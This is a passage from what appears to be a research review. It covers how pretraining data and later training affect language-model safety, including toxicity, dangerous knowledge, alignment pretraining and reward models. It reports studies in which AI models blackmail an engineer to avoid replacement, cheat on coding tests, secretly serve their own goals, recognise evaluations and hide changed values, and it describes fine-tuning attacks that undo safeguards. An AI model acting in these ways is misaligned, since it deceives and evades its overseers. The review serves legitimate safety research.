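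Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, and it worked best for code style. However, for personal information and code, filtering moved the model further than any other method did from the outputs of a much stronger model, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a sign of lost ability. Conditional training roughly matched plain training on language benchmarks but fell behind on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs. A third method, which directly lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence, reduced toxicity but barely helped with personal information or code style. The last two methods gave more weight to better-scoring text and achieved little.

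The same classifiers labelled the training text and graded the results, so the scores don't measure any toxicity that the classifiers miss. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that provoke bad text, the conditional and filtered models resisted better overall than the plain model, but their scores were still getting worse in the last round.

To test whether timing matters, the team switched plain models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of the training data. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. A model trained with markers only late leaked as much after one round of attacks as the model trained with markers throughout did after ten.

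Part of this gap may come from the markers themselves. Models first trained on them late got noticeably worse for about 100 million tokens before recovering, and the shortest run had only about 330 million tokens in total. The comparison also leaves out RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Their results therefore favour early feedback over late feedback when both use the same supervised objective, but don't show that early feedback beats a well-tuned RLHF run.

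### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove

A less toxic base model does not necessarily lead to a less toxic final model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that pretraining on toxic text makes a model easier to steer away from producing it later.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap, and pushing the activations along one direction then disturbs other concepts too. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

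$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means another concept's direction lies along the same line.

They first measured entanglement in a toy network with four-dimensional activations that had to learn twelve patterns from three sources. When one source supplied little data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data rose, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, carefully filtering a corpus would leave toxicity as a rare concept entangled with common ones, so post-training could not suppress it without side effects.

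In the main experiment, the researchers trained OLMo-1B models on mixtures of clean web text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They held the clean text constant at about 20 billion tokens, varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the data, and trained two models on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at telling toxic text from harmless text, and a moderate amount slightly improved general knowledge.

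The team trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a head's activations whether a passage is toxic. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the pretraining data than with none. More heads were also highly accurate, which matters more than the average because steering methods act only on the most accurate heads. The probes show that the heads separate toxic from harmless text, but they don't measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts, so the toy network is the only direct test of the entanglement explanation.

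The steering method shifts the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, weak steering lowered the toxicity score of the clean model from 41.4 to 36.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. It lowered the score of the model with 10% 4chan text from 49.5 to 16.3, and the two models lost almost the same amount of general language ability.

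The advantage was much less clear on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out offensive completions. Strong steering brought the clean model's toxicity score to 13.3, with a loss of 2.88 on ordinary web text, while medium steering brought the 4chan model's score to 14.3, with a loss of 2.85. The two models were therefore about equally toxic for similar damage to general ability.

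Post-training gave a larger difference. The table shows the scores on Real Toxicity Prompts after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, which used preference labels from an AI system.

| 4chan text in pretraining | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 26.4 | 16.0 |

Before any post-training, the clean model had a toxicity score of 31.2 and the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text had a score of 46.1. DPO barely reduced the clean model's toxicity but cut the 10% model's by more than two thirds. Adding toxic text to the pretraining data helped SFT little. The benefit of adding 4chan text began to shrink above 15%.

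The DPO result is surprising because the more toxic base model became the less toxic one after tuning. Under the exact solution, which DPO shares with RLHF, it should have remained the more toxic one. For example, if toxic answers score one point lower than others and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy gives toxic answers 1.5% of the time when the reference policy does so 10% of the time, and 0.14% of the time when the reference policy does so 1% of the time.

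In practice, though, the model has to generalise from a limited set of prompts. The preference data here was general, covering qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A clear internal representation of toxicity may make it easier for a model to extend a general preference for good answers to prompts that invite abuse. This would fit the probe results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total, and forum posts differ from ordinary web pages in style as well as toxicity. Either difference could also explain the results. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weak too. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance. Without steering or post-training, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one.

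### Rewriting harmful pages and adding refusals

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked for a way to teach a model about harmful material without having it imitate the original pages. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, using classifiers based on labels from a GPT-4 model, and then made four changes to the pretraining data:

- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote mildly and moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the harm. One example turns a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.
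- **Refusals.** The worst pages became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why.
- **Moral education.** These dialogues in turn became articles about the ethical point at issue.
- **Tags.** Harmful passages carried a special warning token, inserted at random positions that made up 5% of the text.

The tags also help when the model generates text. At each step, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token. The tags resemble the markers of Korbak and colleagues, except that safe text has no marker.

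The models had 1.7 billion parameters. Immediately after pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the model with the safety changes completed 11%. All the models then went through instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and almost none of them complied with such requests afterwards. This evidence alone would suggest that the pretraining changes were unnecessary.

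The difference returned after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning, as the researchers added each change in turn.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
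| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus tags | About 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly less robust than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The difference is only 5 points, though, and much smaller than the effect of the added data.

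The later rows of the table partly reflect when a model sees safety training. Developers normally use SFT to train a model on dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Putting large numbers of these dialogues into pretraining made the refusals last longer, which is a somewhat different finding from better web text making a model safer. The results with tags support the same reading. When the team introduced tags only during instruction tuning, the success rate after the maths training was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with tags in pretraining.

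The safety changes could also have made the model refuse harmless requests, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they did. Its introduction mentions a modest effect, while its test on 300 harmless but sensitive requests found none. The team never used RLHF, which might have made the standard model's refusals more durable than instruction tuning did.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The unwanted text in these experiments teaches a way of behaving, but other filters are meant to keep a model from learning certain facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model that would know little about the biology relevant to weapons, even after someone deliberately tried to teach it. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

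Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from relevant scientific papers. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether they really contained the unwanted material. More than 90% of documents were cleared without the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents.

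The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with or without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers first had to repair the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on questions with four options. On a version where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading or subjects other than biology.

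The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main post-training method in the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps still takes little computing power for a determined attacker, and they expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power.

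The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They answered well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it had not learned in training. Adding the post-training safeguard helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing the answer. Adding false information about the same topics to midtraining gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

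*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering the pretraining data lowered a model's score on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, code, maths and prose did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much filtering could reduce a highly capable model's knowledge of these weapons.

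Filters are hard to judge in advance, as the Anthropic team's experiments show. The team tested several classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model given a written description of harmful content. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The smaller classifier worked better alone. The artificial documents were evidently a poor guide to how the classifiers would perform on real web pages.

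According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot AI used a related method in October 2026, removing security-related data from the midtraining and reinforcement learning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a released open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of tasks in a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data and 33.3% for its predecessor.

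### Whether facts and behaviour need different treatment

Removing text about dangerous biology worked well, but Li and colleagues found that adding toxic text helped, and Maini and colleagues found that keeping only the safest text did not. O'Brien and colleagues looked for the reason by testing versions of a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*. They found that these versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models, and that they complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

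O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering affects a model's knowledge of facts differently from its tendencies. Only a few documents describe a precise laboratory technique, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Tendencies such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of text. Some examples may also help the model recognise the behaviour and avoid it.

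The evidence for the first half of this idea is fairly direct for 6.9-billion-parameter models and one area of biology. Those models had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and they were tested mainly with multiple-choice questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger and did go through reinforcement learning, but the removal had only a modest effect on it. Moonshot changed the later stages of training and started from an existing base model, which may already have learned a lot about security.

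Hacking may also fit neither category well. Writing an exploit takes some specialised knowledge, but much of the work is ordinary programming, which the company wanted to keep. If reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into longer solutions, as Zhang and colleagues found in arithmetic, removing text about a skill may not be enough when the model has learned its parts elsewhere. The technique O'Brien and colleagues tested would then work best for facts that a model can't derive from other knowledge.

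The evidence for the second half of the idea comes from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues showed that toxic text improved recognition of toxicity and made DPO more effective, but not that the better recognition caused the improvement in DPO. Maini and colleagues found that a model benefits from learning about harmful material, but much of what they added was rewritten or came with a refusal. Even if a model needs to know what abuse looks like, a developer could describe abuse in the training data instead of including large amounts of it. Similarly, a model trained on stories of misaligned AI improved after post-training.

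The older results of Korbak and colleagues are compatible with this. Their filtered model wrote less toxic text, but they measured it without any later training. Li and colleagues also found that the clean model was less toxic until post-training began. None of these teams compared the effects of removing dangerous facts and removing toxic text in the same model, so differences in model size, filters and tests could account for some of the contrast.

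None of these studies reported results from RLHF with a learned reward model either, where toxic pretraining text could have opposing effects. It would make the policy produce more toxic answers at first, which gives the reward model more chances to penalise them. It would also make the reference policy more toxic, so the KL penalty would pull the policy back towards toxic text. And it could make the reward model better at detecting toxicity, since the base models of Li and colleagues became better at this as the share of 4chan text rose. A developer could separate these effects by building the reward model from a base model trained on toxic text and the policy from one that was not, but the policy would then lose whatever made DPO more effective in Li and colleagues' experiment.

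## Experiments that vary what the training data says about AI systems

Web text contains many accounts of how AI systems behave, including science fiction, news reports and research papers on machines that deceive their makers. Post-training teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant. If its training text mostly links AI with lying and resisting shutdown, the model may act that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. This hypothesis is known as self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of developers or users. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

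Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They define a model's alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character. One common picture treats the model as a mixture of characters learned from text:

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid s) = \sum_c P(c\mid s)\,P(\text{misaligned}\mid c, s)$$

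Here $s$ is the prompt, including the statement that the model is an AI, and $c$ is a kind of character the model might play. Suppose the model plays a cooperative machine 60% of the time and a rogue one 40% of the time, and that the cooperative machine misbehaves in 5% of cases and the rogue one in 80%. The model then misbehaves 35% of the time overall. If new documents about AI shift the mixture to 95% cooperative and 5% rogue, the overall rate falls to about 9%, even though each character misbehaves as often as before.

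### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, which included practice with multiple-choice questions. The models differed in what their training text said about AI. The first had ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed documents that discussed AI or that mentioned robots and other intelligent beings negatively. The last two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

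To measure the alignment prior, the team had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

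The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models also had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
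| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect on the base models, and the effect was just as clear on the textbook questions. The misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they matched but did not raise it on the others.

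Random guessing scores 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position regardless of content. Because each question appeared with its answers in both orders, this bias pulls the score towards 50%. The 45% is therefore weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to misbehave.

The filter also removed general writing about software, science and the military. In total it cut 9.3% of pretraining documents, which the team replaced with repeats of other documents. These changes may explain part of the drop from 45% to 31%. Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering. Doing both lowered the base model's rate on the article questions to 4%, but after post-training the filter made little further difference.

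### What lasted through post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe for SFT and DPO but left out reinforcement learning. With the system prompt, the aligned-document model still chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, 9% of the time against 34%.

The misaligned-document model also ended below the unfiltered one, at 21%. Li and colleagues similarly found that toxic forum posts in the training data made toxicity easier for DPO to remove. This differs from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which, with a fixed reward, multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by the same factor in every model. When the system prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, post-training took the unfiltered model from 45% to 41%, a cut in the odds of about 14%. The same cut would have left the misaligned-document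 model at 47% and the aligned-document model at 8%, but they ended at 27% and 12%.

Easier removal in post-training may not fully explain the improvement, because part of it came earlier. The misaligned-document model's misalignment rate dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still training on new documents about misbehaving AI. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this drop.

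The aligned-document model behaved slightly worse after post-training unless the system prompt asked for good behaviour. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in the Olmo 3 data, which mostly cover toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the synthetic documents cover deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Better post-training might have closed much of the gap between the models. OLMo 2 7B, a released model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same system prompt.

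The team also tested how well the lead survived further training. Training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left each model's rate about the same as it was after post-training. The models showed no sign of "elasticity", a pull back towards their pretrained behaviour. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection.

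The post-trained model with aligned documents averaged 45% over seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. The largest drops were 11 points each, on a test of everyday physical reasoning and a test of school science. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team did only one per condition and can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Early or late documents

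Results from the four main models don't show why the aligned documents worked. They might have worked because they were present from the start of training, or because their content closely matched the test. Tice and colleagues also trained models with synthetic documents added only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the end. These versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth or less of the amount in the main models. The table gives the rates on the article questions, with the same system prompt after post-training. The unfiltered model's rate fell from 45% to 34%.

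| When the documents appeared | Aligned documents, base model | Aligned, after post-training | Misaligned documents, base model | Misaligned, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Final billion tokens only | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

The content of the aligned documents seems to matter more than when they appear in training. A small amount added at the end did as well on these questions as a large amount spread over the whole run, although with no system prompt the early documents had a slight advantage (13% against 15%). Developers can therefore add such documents to an existing base model without pretraining it again.

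The misaligned documents lowered the final rate when they appeared throughout training but raised it when they appeared only late. The late versions are the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because 67% and 74% are well above chance and part of the increase survived post-training.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested timing more strictly. A language model inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of web documents, half of them harmful and half harmless by volume. In each comment, it judged the preceding text by a written list of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and followed a special marker for the assistant. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only in the last phase. Both then had the same supervised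 fine-tuning.

The model with early comments followed the written values more faithfully. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the fine-tuning had targeted. Late comments gave no improvement over ordinary pretraining on these dilemmas. The early model's lead on them was 19 points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair of models trained on 100 billion tokens. Late comments made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals, as early comments did.

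These gains depended on the fine-tuning data that followed. The same generator wrote the fine-tuning answers, working from the same values, and included first-person reflections in them. The gains shrank when Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead. The experiment included no preference training or reinforcement learning, so it did not test whether the advantage of starting early would survive a reward that favors different behavior.

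The two results on timing can both be right. Tice and colleagues tested their models on questions very similar to the documents, and for such questions it may be enough to add the documents late in training. The dilemmas were less similar to anything in the comments, and starting early helped with those.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

A test at OpenAI, a larger developer, was less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the documents that Tice and colleagues had published. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable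 rewards in maths, code and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, with the aligned-document model best and the misaligned-document model worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for the documents to help.

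Training on aligned rather than misaligned documents made little difference on seven tests of chat behaviour. The tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The aligned-document model did better on the blackmail test, while the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of document.

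In the remaining tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others set coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained for the experiment | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
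| Synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | 340 million tokens |
| How it entered training | Mixed with ordinary text, early or late | On its own, after pretraining |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, no safety data |
| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

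The amount of text is unlikely to explain the weaker result by itself, since 340 million tokens is not far below the 500 million that worked in the late versions, though the 340 million may have been a much smaller share of everything the model had trained on. Timing could matter more. OpenAI's late documents changed answers to similar questions but not behaviour elsewhere, and Minder and colleagues saw roughly the same with late comments. OpenAI suggests that the effects of earlier documents might last longer.

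The experiments differed in the kind of post-training they used, as well as the amount. DPO with safety examples reinforces a good alignment prior because it rewards some of the same behaviour. Rewards for correct maths and working code do not address whether an AI should deceive anyone, and a long run of such training may move the model away from what the documents taught it. OpenAI reports that more reinforcement learning changed the chat and agent results more than the documents did. The added reinforcement learning improved results on every chat test except blackmail.

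The two teams hardly disagree about how far the effect generalizes. Both found an effect on questions that resemble the documents. Tice and colleagues did not test agents because their models were too weak, so their 9% figure is not evidence about how an agent behaves with real tools.

### Recognising tests and invented documents

A model may also score well because it recognises that it is being tested. The synthetic documents describe AI systems in artificial-looking dilemmas, often in safety experiments, and the test questions pose the same kind of dilemma. After training on thousands of such documents, the model could learn that these situations are usually evaluations and that one answer is approved. OpenAI raises this possibility about all such interventions and did not control for it. It would fit the odd result that documents about bad AI and documents about good AI both improved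 some chat scores. OpenAI's own guess, which would also fit, is that either kind of document makes the topic of alignment more prominent and so helps the model pick up good behaviour during reinforcement learning.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) speculates that a model that recognises the synthetic articles as fabrications might learn to distrust its developers, in ways that would be hard to notice. A capable model could recognise them because language models are good at guessing who wrote a text and why, and the articles describe events that no other document in the training data mentions. No experiment here has found this effect, but none tested for it, and the models that Tice and colleagues trained were probably too weak to show it.

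### Documents that explain principles

Anthropic has reported better results with documents that describe a character and its reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem seen in a fictional scenario where Claude, Anthropic's model, reads company emails and learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

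Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and that in other situations the model did what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in such a story. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In terms of the mixture of characters, safety training had improved the Claude character but left the model's general idea of an AI mostly unchanged.

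The team then tried to change that general idea. They trained a base model on fictional stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and then on a small amount of ordinary chat data. Just 14 million tokens of stories significantly lowered the rate of misaligned actions, though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

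To test whether the gain lasted, Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, with and without first training it on the constitution documents. The versions trained on the documents started out better and stayed better, both on the blackmail-type scenarios and on a broad automated audit. This experiment is closer to RLHF than OpenAI's, but it is an easier test of persistence because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

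The earlier experiment makes the success of these stories puzzling. Tice and colleagues had also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it did much worse than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suspected that fiction uses too many tokens on plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply a lesson from a harmless story to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's models were more capable, and many of its stories give the character's reasons for each choice. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories matter.

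There is evidence from supervised fine-tuning that it helps to include the reasons for good behavior in training examples. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the test lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of a different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did equally well. The model trained on advice also did best on a broad audit, where direct training on test-like cases had helped much less.

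Even so, the documents did not fully change how the model described itself. Its answers were closer to the constitution when it was asked what Claude thinks than when it was asked what "you" think. Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic about the general problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

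### When later examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work by rules such as giving priority to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Because the world is fictional, pretraining can't have taught the model anything about the charter.

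In one experiment, researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing AI dispatchers who follow a charter. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. Because these assignments were consistent with both motives, the documents determined which one the model adopted. When the charter and the lowest price later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

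The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for it about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

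The models only partly followed rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. Even with fine-tuning that consistently favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the team replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with general descriptions. Much of the effect seems to come from examples, even when they appear in documents. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, likewise found that chat fine-tuning was effective at giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

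The documents had less effect when the later training stage was reinforcement learning. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34% over a control when the later stage was imitation, but by only 8% when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The training cases were ambiguous in both, so the rewards did not favour either motive. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheap crew. This result, from a setting where the researchers controlled every document about the subject, fits OpenAI's finding that the effects faded during reasoning training.

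Most of these results come from single runs in one simple world, and Baines and colleagues expect that large developers have better recipes. The 2% result still matters for RLHF because human preference data is rarely that clean. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, for example, labellers disagreed with the researchers. Random disagreement would do less harm than 164 examples that all favour the same wrong motive, but labellers can share a bias, such as a liking for flattery or confident answers. A reward model trained on their choices would apply that bias to every answer the policy samples, including in situations where the documents about good AI were supposed to help.

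## Comparisons of reward models built on different pretrained models

A reward model is built from a pretrained language model, so it can also have biases that no labeller shares. Pretraining can therefore influence both a policy's answers and how the reward model scores them.

Researchers study how the choice of pretrained model affects a reward model by training reward models from different language models on the same preference comparisons. These experiments use learned preferences instead of automatic checks, so they are more directly relevant to RLHF than most of the work on maths and code.

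### Accuracy from the same preference data

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 released chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models. It trained them all on the same small preference dataset, with a learning rate chosen separately for each, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better answer higher. Developers usually build on Llama 3, but the best alternative of similar size scored 3% to 14% higher. Models from the Qwen2.5 family and Google's open Gemma 2 family were consistently better.

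Chat models also differ in their post-training, which strongly affected reward model scores. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9. Starting instead from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, which has the same base model, raised the score to 84.2, mostly through better judgement of safety and difficult conversations. The later Tülu 3 checkpoints led to scores of 81.6 (after DPO) and 80.2 (after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

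Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for an effect of the pretraining data. They estimated how familiar each model was with code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange from the probability it gave to sample documents. Adding these estimates to a formula based mainly on benchmark results reduced its average error in predicting reward-model scores from 3.2% to 1.7%. But a stronger model gives most text a higher probability whether or not it trained on that text, so the estimates may partly measure general ability.

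### Reward models that differ only by chance

Two reward models with similar accuracy on a benchmark can reward different answers during RLHF. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, an older Google language model. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and which text was sampled from a shared corpus. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

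On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time. Reward models also rated the choices of models with the same pretraining seed more favourably than the choices of models with different seeds, and this gap remained in larger models.

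Agreement between the reward models fell further during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The policy became tuned to the reward model that trained it, and other reward models gave its answers lower scores. Even chance differences in pretraining can therefore affect the policy through the reward.

Combining the scores of five reward models reduced the problem, and worked better when the models had different pretraining seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. It did not help with mistakes that all five made. For example, policies trained for summary quality still became too wordy. All five models had the same pretraining corpus and preference data, so a bias from either source could remain after averaging.

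### Values in one-word answers

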